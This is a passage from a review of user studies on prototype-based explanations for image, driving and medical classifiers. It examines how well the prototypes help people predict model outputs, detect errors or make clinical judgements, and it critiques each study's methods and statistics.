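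Whole examples mainly helped people predict the classifier's correct answers in categories they did not know well, whereas saliency maps helped them notice its errors in familiar categories.

One plausible reason is that people learn an unfamiliar category from its examples. Somebody who has never heard of a breed of dog can recognise it after seeing two examples, and will then predict the classifier's answer whenever the classifier is right. This learning raises the score for forward prediction, but it is the kind of learning that the recipe experiment measured.

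### Anticipating a driving program's failures

Researchers have also tried prototypes on programs that act instead of labelling things. In 2023, Eoin Kenny, Mycal Tucker and Julie Shah introduced the prototype-wrapper network, or PW-Net, which they add to a program that has already learned a task such as driving a simulated racing car. The program converts its view of the track into an embedding. The wrapper compares this embedding with those of prototypes, each a typical situation for one action, such as braking or turning left, and the similarities determine what the car does. People chose the prototypes by hand.

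Kenny and colleagues reported that users who saw the prototypes were better at judging when to trust the program and did better at their task than users who saw standard explanations or none. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* describes the same study as evidence that hand-picked prototypes let people predict successes and failures. This is one of the more encouraging results for prototypes, partly because the prototypes affected the car's actions.

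The follow-up in March 2026 replaced the hand-picked prototypes with ones that an algorithm selects, one for each action. The car drove as well as before. Its average score was 220.9, against 220.7 with the hand-picked prototypes and 219.6 with the original program. The researchers then ran the user study with two groups of 25.

Each person looked at 20 situations and rated, on a five-point scale, whether the car would drive safely. Ten came from the ordinary track, where the car had driven safely. The other ten came from a modified version with new types of road and red obstacles, where it had failed. The task is a kind of error detection in which people judge whether the program will go wrong before they see what it does.

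On the ordinary track, the two groups gave similar ratings. On the modified one, people without an explanation tended to think the car would be safe, while people who had seen the prototypes gave ratings closer to the truth. If the prototypes had simply made people pessimistic, their ratings for the ordinary track would have fallen too.

However, every ordinary situation was safe and every unusual one was a failure. Participants who had seen prototypes from the ordinary track could have done well by rating anything that looked different as dangerous. That strategy would be useful to a passenger, but it requires no knowledge of how the car chooses between braking and turning. The control group had no such pictures to compare with. To test whether participants understood the car or only noticed unfamiliar scenes, the researchers could have included unusual roads that the car handled well and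 ordinary bends where it crashed.

The researchers also plotted the ratings without reporting averages, significance tests or confidence intervals for the two groups, so a reader cannot tell how large the difference was or how easily it could have arisen by chance. With two groups of 25, the study had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large, and could easily have missed a smaller one. The finding that prototypes did not raise overall confidence is therefore weak evidence that they have no effect on it.

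Participants also rated how well each prototype represented its action. They rated the automatic and hand-picked prototypes similarly for acceleration, and slightly preferred the hand-picked ones for the other actions. The researchers take this to mean that the automatic prototypes are about as interpretable as the hand-picked ones. But the ratings measure only how well people think a picture suits an action, and a prototype that looks odd to people could still be a better guide to what the car will do.

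### Liking examples

The largest of these studies asked people mainly for their impressions. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, added examples to QuickDraw, an online platform where people draw something and a program tries to recognise it. When the program failed, some of the 1,150 users saw "normative" examples, typical drawings of the thing they had meant to draw. Others saw "comparative" examples, similar drawings of other things. A user whose avocado was not recognised might see typical avocados, or pears that looked like their drawing.

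Users who saw typical drawings felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve people's opinion of it. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the system's limitations and surprised people.

These users had just watched the program fail, and a row of neat avocados may have suggested that the drawing was at fault. That would explain why they came away thinking more highly of the program. The pears show more about what the program confuses with an avocado, so a lower opinion might have been more accurate. Cai and colleagues measured self-reported understanding, so we don't know which group could have predicted the program's next mistake. Students had likewise preferred seeing one artist's paintings together, although they learned less from that arrangement.

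This result also complicates the hope that people would notice an error more easily from a neat prototype than from a similar-looking neighbour. Typical examples may make the difference visible, but people still have to decide whether the program or the input is at fault.

Jeya Vikranth Jeyakumar and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, asked paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare several kinds of explanation for the decisions of neural networks that classified images, text, audio and sensor readings. The workers preferred explanations by example for everything except text, where they preferred highlighted words. The examples were again nearest neighbours, the training cases that the network represented most similarly to the new one.

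This is evidence that people like examples across very different kinds of data, but not that examples help them, because nobody had to use the explanations for anything. In the recipe experiment, by contrast, people did better with prototypes but did not prefer them. People may prefer highlighted words for text simply because they can read a sentence with a few words marked much faster than three more sentences.

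### Where the results agree, and where they are too weak

The most consistent result is that people's impressions are a poor guide to their performance. Glasgow and colleagues' participants predicted the classifier better than the control group when they were shown neighbours, but were slightly less confident (4.75 compared with 4.89 on a seven-point scale). The difference in confidence is small and may not be reliable, because the researchers treated each of the roughly 6,000 ratings as independent. But it fits with the recipe experiment, where better performance did not lead to a preference, and with the Kannada digits experiment, where people considered the examples shown with errors helpful even though they mostly missed the errors.

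There is also reasonable evidence that examples draw people towards the model's answer. One research group found that examples made the network's mistakes with digits seem more correct, and another found that they made people worse at recognising baseball. Both used control groups. Both also used nearest neighbours as the examples, but none of these studies compared neighbours with class prototypes on the same errors.

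The strongest evidence that whole-example prototypes help people is about learning what a cluster or category contains. The evidence that they help people understand a classifier comes mainly from the driving studies, in which the program controlled a car rather than sorting things into classes. None of the experiments with class prototypes both asked people to predict the labels of a classifier that was sometimes wrong and used randomly chosen examples as a control.

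If the prototypes raised people's scores by half a standard deviation, such an experiment would need only about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Glasgow and colleagues had roughly that many per group. The MMD-critic pilot, the only one of these studies to compare prototypes with random images, had three or four people in total.

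## Experiments in which people see image parts as prototypes

People who see a part-prototype next to the image region it matched can compare the two, so they may notice when a network has misidentified a bird's species. With practice, they may also learn to predict the network's answers.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran what they believe were the first user studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Sunnie Kim, who led the team, is not the Been Kim who led the work on the Bayesian Case Model and MMD-critic. The team also tested GradCAM and BagNet, which produce heatmaps, a kind of saliency map. GradCAM makes heatmaps for a network that has already been trained, while BagNet is itself a network, which decides by adding up evidence from small regions of the image. The team ran 19 studies, each with 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

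### Simplified displays and hidden names

ProtoPNet's full explanation of one prediction contains ten prototypes, the photographs they come from, ten heatmaps, and a similarity score and weight for each prototype. After pilot studies, Kim and colleagues cut this down to little more than the pairs of matching regions.

ProtoTree's explanations had to be simplified more. The tree had 511 decision points and took up to ten decisions to classify a photograph, which overwhelmed people in the pilots. In the main study, participants saw all but the last two of the network's decisions and made those two themselves, by judging whether each prototype was present in the photograph. Their two yes-or-no answers selected one of four species.

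The researchers also hid the names of the predicted and true species. Otherwise, a participant who knew what a hairy woodpecker looks like could have checked the label without using the explanation. The experiments therefore test whether people can spot a mistake from the pictures alone. Someone who could look up the name in a field guide might do better.

### Accepting wrong predictions

In one task, a form of error detection, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four different predictions about the same photograph and tried to choose the correct prediction. The table gives the results for bird photographs.

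| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct prediction chosen from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

People who saw ProtoPNet's explanations accepted more than half of its incorrect predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, meaning that people who see an explanation tend to believe the prediction even when it is wrong.

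The evidence of bias is weaker for ProtoPNet than for GradCAM. Participants' scores varied so much that the average of 53.6% is not reliably different from the 50% expected by chance. ProtoPNet also had the largest gap between right and wrong predictions, at 19.6 percentage points, so its explanations did contain some information about mistakes. These participants would have judged about 60% of predictions correctly if half of the predictions had been right.

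With ProtoTree, the gap was only 3.2 points. In a second version of the task, participants picked the first decision in the tree that they disagreed with. Accuracy was about 53% in both versions, not significantly better than chance. Participants answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so they understood decision trees and probably had trouble judging the prototypes.

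Kim and colleagues compared their results with chance rather than with a group that saw no explanations, because people who saw neither names nor explanations would have had no relevant information. Chance is a sensible baseline for the choice among four predictions, but not for the decision to accept a prediction, because people have some general level of trust in an AI even without relevant information. ProtoPNet's displays made people more sceptical if they would have accepted 70% of the wrong predictions without an explanation, but more credulous if they would have accepted 40%.

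### Choosing among four predictions

People chose the correct prediction 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. But the researchers used only photographs that the network had classified correctly, so its answer was always the right species. It is therefore unclear from the score whether people were predicting the network's answer or identifying the bird. They saw four sets of pictures, one of which showed parts of the right species, and could have identified the bird by comparing it with these. Ordinary photographs of the same four species might have helped as much.

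Kim and colleagues tested the two abilities separately for the heatmaps, but did not ask the ProtoPNet or ProtoTree participants to predict the network's output. When the network explained by GradCAM was wrong, people identified its answer 53.6% of the time but the correct species only 26.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. The heatmaps gave them some idea of what the network had answered, but didn't help them find the right answer.

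ProtoPNet's 54.5% is probably a best case, because people might have done worse on photographs that it misclassified, as they did with GradCAM and BagNet. With GradCAM, people chose the correct species 71.2% of the time when the network was right and far less often when it was wrong. With BagNet, they chose correctly 45.6% of the time when the network was right and 32.0% when it was wrong.

With ProtoTree, participants reached the right species 33.8% of the time. They had to make the network's last two decisions themselves by judging whether a prototype was present in the photograph. Somebody who got each decision right 58% of the time would reach the right species about 34% of the time. The network had made both decisions correctly on every one of these photographs, so participants usually ended up at a different species from the network.

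### Do people and networks see the same resemblance?

Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching region. For ProtoTree, their ratings barely correlated with the network's scores (0.06), which is direct evidence against the premise that the model's measure of similarity resembles a person's.

The result for ProtoPNet is less clear. Its scores are not comparable from one photograph to another, so Kim and colleagues correlated ranks instead. They took a negative correlation to indicate agreement, presumably because the best match has rank 1. The correlation was −0.25 in one task (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in the other (p = 0.12), neither of which is significant. These p-values are what ten data points would give, perhaps one for each of the ten prototypes. With ten points, even a correlation of −0.6 would not be significant, so the data are compatible with anything from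 no agreement to a moderate amount.

A deletion test by Xu-Darme and colleagues raises another doubt about the ProtoTree result. Deleting the pixels marked by ProtoTree's original display hardly changed the similarity score. HIVE's participants may therefore have been looking at the wrong part of the photograph, and some of the disagreement would then come from the display rather than from how the network measures similarity. Both problems mislead viewers, but a better display could fix only the one caused by the display.

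### Confidence and preference

Across the methods, participants rated their understanding of the explanations at 3.8 on average after the task, on a scale where 3 is fair and 4 is good. The average dropped to 3.5 after they saw their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better.

People also said they would give up some accuracy to keep explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points in high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars. They therefore valued explanations most where a missed error would do the most harm, although they had just accepted most of the wrong predictions they saw.

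### Recognisable parts but poor matches

Davoodi and colleagues make several criticisms of HIVE. It tested only two part-prototype networks, on one set of photographs, and asked for fine-grained ratings, which people interpret differently. It used the networks' rectangular boxes, which can cover much more than the region that matched. It hid the similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by species, although networks like ProtoPNet compare a photograph with the prototypes of every species at once. It also judged prototypes by the true species, though participants may not have known the small differences between 200 kinds of bird.

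The criticism of the boxes is the strongest, given what Xu-Darme and colleagues found. The criticism of the ratings weakens the correlations but not the results from the choice among four predictions, which participants got either right or wrong. Whether the scores should have been hidden is harder to judge, because showing them is more faithful to how the network decides but also lets people answer without looking at the pictures.

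Davoodi and colleagues tested six part-prototype networks on images of birds, of cars, and of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. The six included Deformable ProtoPNet, which lets the pieces of a prototype move relative to one another, and SPARROW, which trains prototypes to be distinct and narrow in scope. The researchers outlined the area where the heatmap was strongest instead of drawing boxes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had to get a perfect score on a test before they could take part.

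| Network | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar | Network's decisions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.18% | 42.98% | 92.86% |
| ProtoTree | 89.56% | 34.97% | Not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.50% | 40.41% | 96.01% |
| ProtoPool | 61.11% | 31.71% | 48.77% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.26% | 35.03% | 89.92% |
| SPARROW | 51.79% | 36.74% | 85.40% |

People compared two prototypes at a time and chose the better one, both or neither. The instructions asked them to imagine somebody pointing to the marked region and saying that the picture showed a bird because of that part. A woodpecker's head and a sparrow's head both pass this test easily, but the network's task was to identify which of 200 species a bird belonged to. TesNet's 95.18% therefore shows that its prototypes nearly always mark a recognisable part of the subject, but not that people can see how the part distinguishes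 one species from another.

The matches did much worse. People saw each prototype next to a region that the network had matched to it in a new photograph, and decided whether the two were conceptually similar. The researchers used the prototypes that were most important to each classification, which should have favoured the networks. But for every network, people judged fewer than half of the matches similar. This included TesNet, whose prototypes were almost all acceptable.

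These percentages would be easier to interpret with a standard for comparison. Davoodi and colleagues included pairs of patches that ACE, an automatic method for finding visual concepts, had grouped together, and people judged 30.56% of those pairs similar. But we don't know how often people would judge two heads of the same species similar if an expert chose them, or two patches chosen at random. The instructions also asked people to select the more similar of two pairs, and only then mentioned the options "both" and "none", so people may have passed over a fairly good match because it appeared next to a better one.

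Still, two research teams using different displays and questions found that people often fail to see how matched image parts resemble each other. Better outlines did not solve the problem, but they were based on the same heatmaps and may share some of their errors.

Davoodi and colleagues found a likely reason while preparing the experiments. They trained TesNet to sort the animals into seven classes with only one prototype per class. It was right about 88% of the time, even though the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. To be classified correctly, a photograph of a fox only has to be closer to the fox prototype than to the other six. A similarity of 0.3 is enough if the others are all 0.1. Viewers who see the fox prototype next to its match expect the two to look alike, but correct classification doesn't require this.

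### Reading the answer from the numbers

The last column of the table shows the best result for part-prototypes in any of these experiments, from a forward-prediction task. People saw a photograph with the ten prototypes that matched it most strongly and guessed which class ProtoPNet had chosen. They guessed correctly 96.01% of the time.

One strength of the task is that numbers replaced the class names, so people couldn't rely on what they knew about birds or cars. Another is that the researchers didn't require the network's decision to be correct, so participants couldn't get the answer by assuming it was. HIVE also hid the class names, but when people chose among four of ProtoPNet's predictions, they saw only photographs that the network had classified correctly.

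However, the display also showed each prototype's class number and a confidence level, which was 100% for the strongest match and lower for the rest. Suppose seven of the ten prototypes belong to species 112, including the three strongest matches, while two belong to species 31 and one to species 58. Anyone would answer 112, even with the pictures covered. The instructions told people to look at the numbers and explained that the AI chooses a species by how similar and how frequent its prototypes are. People were paid only if they did clearly better than guessing, which gave them a good reason to rely on the numbers.

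The other columns suggest that many did. People rejected about 60% of ProtoPNet's matches as dissimilar, but could predict almost all of its decisions. They predicted ProtoPNet better than TesNet, although TesNet did better on both measures of appearance. If people had worked out the answers by comparing the pictures, closer matches should have produced better predictions.

In HIVE, people saw ProtoPNet's matches without class numbers or scores and chose the right answer from four only 54.5% of the time. The studies differed in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to the numbers, but the gap also suggests that the numbers helped people. To settle this, an experiment could show one group the usual display and another the same numbers and confidence levels without pictures. If both groups scored 96%, that would show the pictures did not help people make predictions.

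The result still has some value, because ProtoPNet does add up similarity scores by class, and people can evidently follow that step. They also understood HIVE's simple decision tree. The earlier step, in which the network computes how similar two regions are, is harder to understand, and a display that prints the similarity scores lets people skip it.

Davoodi and colleagues also left out some of the harder cases. They kept a photograph only if the network reached the same decision with its ten strongest prototypes as with all of them. This is a sensible way to ensure that the display contains enough evidence, but the 96.01% therefore doesn't apply to ProtoPNet's other decisions.

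The filter matters most for ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes. Only 12% of its decisions about birds stayed the same with ten prototypes, and only 39% did with 100 of its 202. On the photographs that passed the filter, each prototype came with three class numbers instead of one, and people correctly predicted 48.77% of the decisions. If that rate held for birds, people shown ten prototypes would correctly predict only about 6% of all ProtoPool's decisions, not counting lucky guesses. Sharing prototypes shortens the whole list, but here it made individual decisions much harder to follow.

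### A study cited as support for part-prototypes

Karolczak and Stefanowski cite a "human-centric study" as evidence that showing people part-prototypes "truly enhances interpretability". They almost certainly mean the study by Davoodi and colleagues, subtitled *A Human Centric Analysis*. They cite it again when they describe similarity-based reasoning as people's preferred way of understanding.

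If so, the study supports neither claim. It can't show that interpretability was enhanced, because it had no comparison group with no explanations or another kind of explanation. It also did not test whether people preferred to reason by similarity. Its strongest result may depend on class numbers, and its most direct evidence about similarity is that people rejected most of the matches. Davoodi and colleagues themselves conclude more cautiously that the networks differ greatly and that some have severe problems, chiefly the poor resemblance between prototypes and the regions they match.

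### Guessing the class from its prototypes

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) tested prototypes with a game of "Guess who?". Fifteen people saw the prototypes for one of ten everyday classes, such as snowmobiles, and had to name the class. They were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet's prototypes and 55% of the time with ProtoTree's.

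ProtoPNet's score shows that people could recognise its prototypes, but not that they could predict the network's classifications. Its prototypes come from training photographs with the correct labels, so people could recognise a ski or a snowmobile track even if the network misclassified most new snowmobiles. ProtoTree had a disadvantage because its prototypes don't belong to particular classes. In the researchers' example, the prototypes on the path to "snowmobile" suggested an aeroplane until the last one, which showed snow.

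The same participants judged how useful each prototype was for identifying its class. Only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's counted as fully useful, which seems to mean that everybody called them useful. Even if each of 15 people independently had a 90% chance of calling a prototype useful, all 15 would call only about 21% of the prototypes useful. The study is therefore better evidence that few prototypes were obviously useful to everyone than that most were useless.

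Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also examined the prototypes and found many repeats. Five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe, a water bird, showed its neck. To find out why, they made pictures of simple solid shapes, so that they knew what each class contained. In one set, each of three classes had two shapes that appeared in no other class. ProtoPNet learned two prototypes for each class, but both showed the same shape. One shape was enough to identify the class, so nothing in training required the network to learn the other. A player of "Guess who?" could therefore name the class correctly every time without learning that it had a second shape.

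### Recent attempts to make prototypes clearer

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have focused on whether people can tell what a prototype represents. Michalski and colleagues tested YoursProtoP, their method for splitting prototypes that mix concepts, with 54 people, 18 each for birds, cars and pets. Each person saw ten prototypes from PIP-Net. If participants thought a prototype was inconsistent, they sorted its patches into concept A, concept B or something else. After the split, they said whether the two new prototypes were more consistent.

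| Photographs | Prototypes judged inconsistent | New prototypes judged more consistent | Agreement between participants on sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

The high figures for inconsistency come from the ten worst prototypes in each network, which an algorithm had picked out, so they don't describe PIP-Net's prototypes in general. The ratings may also overstate the improvement, because participants were judging their own work after spending between six and ten minutes on around 100 decisions. Splitting some prototypes at random would have shown how much improvement they would have reported anyway. For birds, at least, an automatic measure supports their ratings, as the average purity of the split prototypes rose from 0.84 to 0.90.

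Michalski and colleagues think agreement on pets was low because those prototypes may have contained more than two concepts, so people had to choose which distinction to make. One person might separate ears from eyes, while another separates light fur from dark. Each would get a network whose prototypes made sense to them but perhaps not to the other.

This approach changes the network until it makes the distinctions that a particular person makes, rather than testing whether people see the resemblance that the network has learned. That could make the network's answers easier to predict, but the study measured only how consistent the prototypes looked.

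In one task in the user study for *ProDG*, whose prototypes are generated pictures, people picked which of two sets of prototypes better matched a photograph. One set came from the classes that most strongly activated the network, and the other from classes chosen at random. On photographs of everyday objects, people picked the right set 73% of the time, compared with 57% and 59% for two earlier methods. People did worse on birds, which look more alike.

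This is at most a weak form of forward prediction. If the photograph shows a tortoise and only one set of pictures shows shells, people can choose correctly without knowing anything about the network. The paper describes the task in different ways, at one point as a choice between prototypes for different classes. It doesn't give the number of participants.

People also ranked the three methods by how well they reflected the model's decision. ProDG came first with an average rank of 1.85, followed by InfoDisent at 1.95 and EPIC at 2.20. The paper reports the two smaller gaps as significant but not the largest one, between ProDG and EPIC. This can't be right, because the test applies the same threshold to all three gaps. The paper probably reversed the description by mistake. Participants had no independent way to know how the model had decided, so they could only judge which explanation looked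 more convincing.

Pardyl and colleagues ran the most informative of these newer studies, testing DisParQ, PIP-Net and CFM with 120 people. Participants rated DisParQ's prototypes significantly higher than the others for consistently showing the same part. They also chose which of four marked regions in a new image corresponded to a prototype. They were right 69% of the time with DisParQ, 60% with PIP-Net and 53% with CFM, compared with 25% for guessing.

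Unlike a rating, the second task has a right answer. If that answer is the region the network assigned to the prototype, people were predicting one step of the network's computation. Participants in Davoodi and colleagues' study could skip that step, but here no class number revealed the region. People found the prototypes in new images only 69% of the time, but this result is more useful than another set of high ratings.

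To predict the label, people would also have to know how the parts combine. Pardyl and colleagues estimate how much each part matters by removing it and measuring how far the score of the predicted class falls. The four most important parts account for between 56% and 100% of the total fall, so a display of four parts can leave out almost half of the evidence. Their participants judged prototypes one at a time, and never had to predict which class the network would assign to the whole image or judge whether its prediction was wrong.

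## Studies with clinicians

Online workers can judge whether two image parts look alike, but few know which similarities matter. For medical images, clinicians often know, because they have learned from many patients how diseases usually appear. Most studies with clinicians measure whether prototypes improve their decisions. This is a more realistic test than guessing a bird's species, but it doesn't measure whether clinicians can predict the model's output.

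### Illness scripts

In 1984, Paul Feltovich and Howard Barrows introduced illness scripts, or mental pictures of diseases, to medical education. They divided each script into three parts: the conditions that make the disease likely, the fault in the body, and the signs and symptoms that follow. A script for lung cancer might include years of smoking, cells growing out of control, and a persistent cough with a spiky nodule on a scan. On this account, a doctor compares a new patient with several scripts and looks for the best fit.

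Karolczak and Stefanowski treat a script as a mental prototype that a real case can correct, but a script contains much more than a picture does. A picture of a typical nodule shows one consequence of the disease and omits the patient's smoking history and the reason the edges are spiky. A clinician may therefore accept that two nodules look alike and still reasonably diagnose them differently.

### Adding prototypes to a prediction

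*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest test of what prototypes add. The researchers adapted ProtoPNet to estimate gestational age, or how far a pregnancy has progressed, from an ultrasound image of the foetus's head. The model gives a range of about two weeks, such as 18 to 20 weeks. To keep the display short, the researchers removed the model's weaker connections, so that four prototypes accounted for an average of 80% of its reasoning, up from 42%.

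Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar (a doctor in specialist training) judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first stage, saw the model's estimates in the second, and saw its estimates and prototypes in the third.

| Stage | Average error | Estimates within the model's range | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 23.5 days | 35% | Not applicable |
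| With the model's estimates | 15.7 days | 70% | 0.65 |
| With estimates and prototypes | 14.3 days | 73% | 0.71 |

The weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate towards the model's. If a person's first estimate is 200 days, the model's is 220 and the person's final estimate is 213, the weight is 13/20, or 0.65.

The model's estimates reduced the average error by a third (p = 0.008). Adding prototypes reduced it by another 1.4 days, but this further reduction was not significant (p = 0.6). That test treats the two stages as if different people had taken part in each. A paired test on the ten individual changes that Nicolson and colleagues report gives a p-value of about 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse.

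The study can't rule out a useful benefit, because with ten people who varied this much, it could reliably detect only an average change of about 4.3 days. Detecting a change of 1.4 days would take about 80 clinicians. Everyone also did the stages in the same order, so some of the small improvement may have come from practice.

On its own, the model had an average error of 9.4 days, so people would have had a lower average error if they had copied it. But the task was unusual for sonographers, who normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart, and are not trained to judge age by eye. They knew foetal ultrasound well but probably had nothing like an illness script for this task.

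### Why some clinicians improved and others got worse

Six of the ten clinicians made smaller errors with prototypes than with estimates alone, and four made larger ones. The changes ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse.

One of the two clinicians who improved by 7.1 days had agreed with the model on 49% of images in the second stage and 98% in the third. This clinician said seeing which parts of an image the model used had increased their trust and understanding. Another clinician's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error grew by 4.4 days. They said the explanations had made them lose interest in the algorithm's predictions, so they had not revealed them.

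The model was usually more accurate than the clinicians, so moving towards its estimates would tend to reduce their errors. A convincing display could have had this effect without teaching anyone how the model worked. The improvement of the other clinician who improved by 7.1 days is harder to explain this way, because their agreement with the model rose only from 29% to 37%. This clinician said the algorithm had suggested where to look, so the prototypes may have helped them read the images for themselves.

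Clinicians who rated the explanations as more helpful also tended to reduce their error more (a correlation of 0.74). In most of the earlier experiments, people's impressions were a poor guide to their performance. The correlation here may have arisen because clinicians who found the prototypes convincing both followed the model and called its explanations helpful. Nothing the researchers recorded before the third stage, including age, experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit.

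Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance by comparing the model's estimate with each person's own first estimate. People relied on the model appropriately if they moved towards its estimate when it was better than their own, or did not when it was worse. They did this on 65.8% of images without prototypes and 69.2% with them, but the difference was not significant. With prototypes, people ignored a better estimate about twice as often as they followed a worse one. The measure does not account for how far people moved, so moving one day towards a much better estimate counts as much as adopting it.

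The prototypes did not increase trust either. Average agreement with the statement "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 out of 5, though this rise could be due to chance (p = 0.084).

### A large improvement with an uncertain cause

In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) found a much larger benefit. Their model classifies EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) into six categories, including seizures. Its prototypes are whole recordings, some typical of one category and others between two, because the patterns form a continuum.

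Eight people who were not EEG experts, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, classified 100 recordings with the AI and the same 100 without it, two weeks apart. They were randomly assigned to start with or without the AI. Average accuracy was 47% without the AI and 71% with it, and everyone improved.

The AI display showed a prototype next to a bar chart of the model's probability for each category. Nobody saw the chart alone, so we cannot tell how much the prototype contributed. In the ultrasound study, the predictions produced most of the improvement, and that could also be true here. One participant said the probabilities were useful. Another thought the AI "seemed to struggle the most with coming up with comparable eeg".

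All seven people who answered a survey felt they had become better at identifying the patterns after the stage with AI. The individual scores allow a rough check of this. The three people who used the AI first later averaged 49% without it, compared with 46% for the five who had not yet used it. The groups are far too small to rule out learning, but the 24-point improvement seems to have depended mostly on having the AI's help at the time.

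Barnett and colleagues also chose EEG recordings that experts largely agreed about. People who trained on clear mammograms had trouble with very unfamiliar ones, and the EEG results may not hold for unusual recordings either.

### When the model is wrong

An improvement in average accuracy can hide harm in the cases where the model is wrong. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues looked at those cases separately in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024). Their model, Proto-Caps, rates how likely a lung nodule is to be cancerous on a scale from 1 to 5. It first scores features that radiologists use, such as how round the nodule is and how sharp its edges are, and it can show a typical example for each score. Users can therefore see in what respect two nodules are alike, which ProtoPNet's boxes do not show.

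Six radiologists judged 36 nodules. For 12, they saw only the model's rating. For another 12, they also saw the feature scores, and for the last 12, they saw the scores and the prototypes. The model was wrong about half the nodules in each set.

The radiologists had a fairly good opinion of the explanations. Five said the feature scores helped them judge whether a nodule was cancerous, and three said the same of the prototypes. Four said the prototypes made their work easier. They described the explanations as a second opinion and a reminder of what to check.

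When the model was right, the radiologists were most accurate with both scores and prototypes. When it was wrong, the scores alone made little difference, but accuracy was lower when prototypes were added. The radiologists also tended to be more confident in the model's wrong ratings when these came with explanations. A later paper about the model, *Proto-Caps*, calls its explanations "persuasive" for this reason.

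This result suggests a risk but does not establish it, because Gallée and colleagues plotted the scores without reporting averages or significance tests. The radiologists saw different nodules with each kind of explanation, and only six nodules in each set had wrong ratings, so a few difficult ones could have caused the drop. They also saw a single flat slice instead of the three-dimensional scan they were used to, which may have made them easier to influence. Four of the six radiologists wanted more information for real diagnoses, including smoking history and earlier tumours, which are part of an illness script but are not visible in a picture of a nodule.

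The model was also wrong far more often in the study than in ordinary testing, where its accuracy was 93%. Suppose prototypes raise radiologists' accuracy by 5 percentage points when the model is right and lower it by 20 when it is wrong. Average accuracy then falls by 7.5 points if half the model's ratings are wrong, but rises by about 3 points if 7% are wrong. Prototypes could therefore make the model's errors more persuasive and still improve average accuracy, although a hospital might not accept them if the extra mistakes were missed cancers.

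In a much larger study, 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI (AuntMinnie, *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*). Some explanations pointed to an area of the X-ray, while others showed similar images from previous cases, which are closer to nearest neighbours than to class prototypes. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Care to Explain?* that the type of explanation affected physicians' accuracy and their trust in the AI, even when the physicians were unaware of this effect.

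Results for other kinds of explanation are also mixed. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse.

### Judging the match itself

In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) asked people with medical training to judge the prototypes directly. Each prototype was a one-second section of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. An ordinary part-prototype network learns its prototypes from recordings labelled with a diagnosis, whereas ProtoSSL first learns recurring patterns from unlabelled recordings and then assigns them to diagnoses.

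The judges were not practising clinicians but seven final-year medical students who had learned to read ECGs and had worked on hospital wards. The researchers adapted their questions from Davoodi and colleagues' study of part-prototypes and used 20 recordings.

| Judgement | ProtoSSL | Prototypes learned with labels |
|---|---|---|
| The prototype is a good example of the diagnosis | 91.4% | 66.4% |
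| The prototype and the new recording are a convincing match | 82.9% | 67.9% |

Both differences have a p-value of 0.0156, the lowest this test can give with seven people, which means that all seven students rated ProtoSSL higher on both questions. But they often disagreed about individual items, with an agreement of 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These ratings are much higher than those in Davoodi and colleagues' study, where people judged fewer than half of the matches similar. Medical training may have helped the students see the resemblance, but they also had an easier task. They knew the predicted diagnosis, and the researchers used only recordings with one dominant abnormality that both networks had diagnosed correctly. The study therefore cannot show whether the students would have rejected a convincing match that supported a wrong diagnosis. Song and colleagues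 acknowledge that they measured whether the explanations were acceptable, not whether they were useful in practice.

The network with the less popular prototypes was slightly more accurate across the full dataset, scoring 0.900 compared with 0.881 for ProtoSSL on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Song and colleagues suggest that training with labels favours patterns that separate diagnoses, even if they are not clear examples of any diagnosis. Clinicians may therefore like a prototype that looks like a textbook case even when it comes from the less accurate model.

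### Does expertise protect people from bad explanations?

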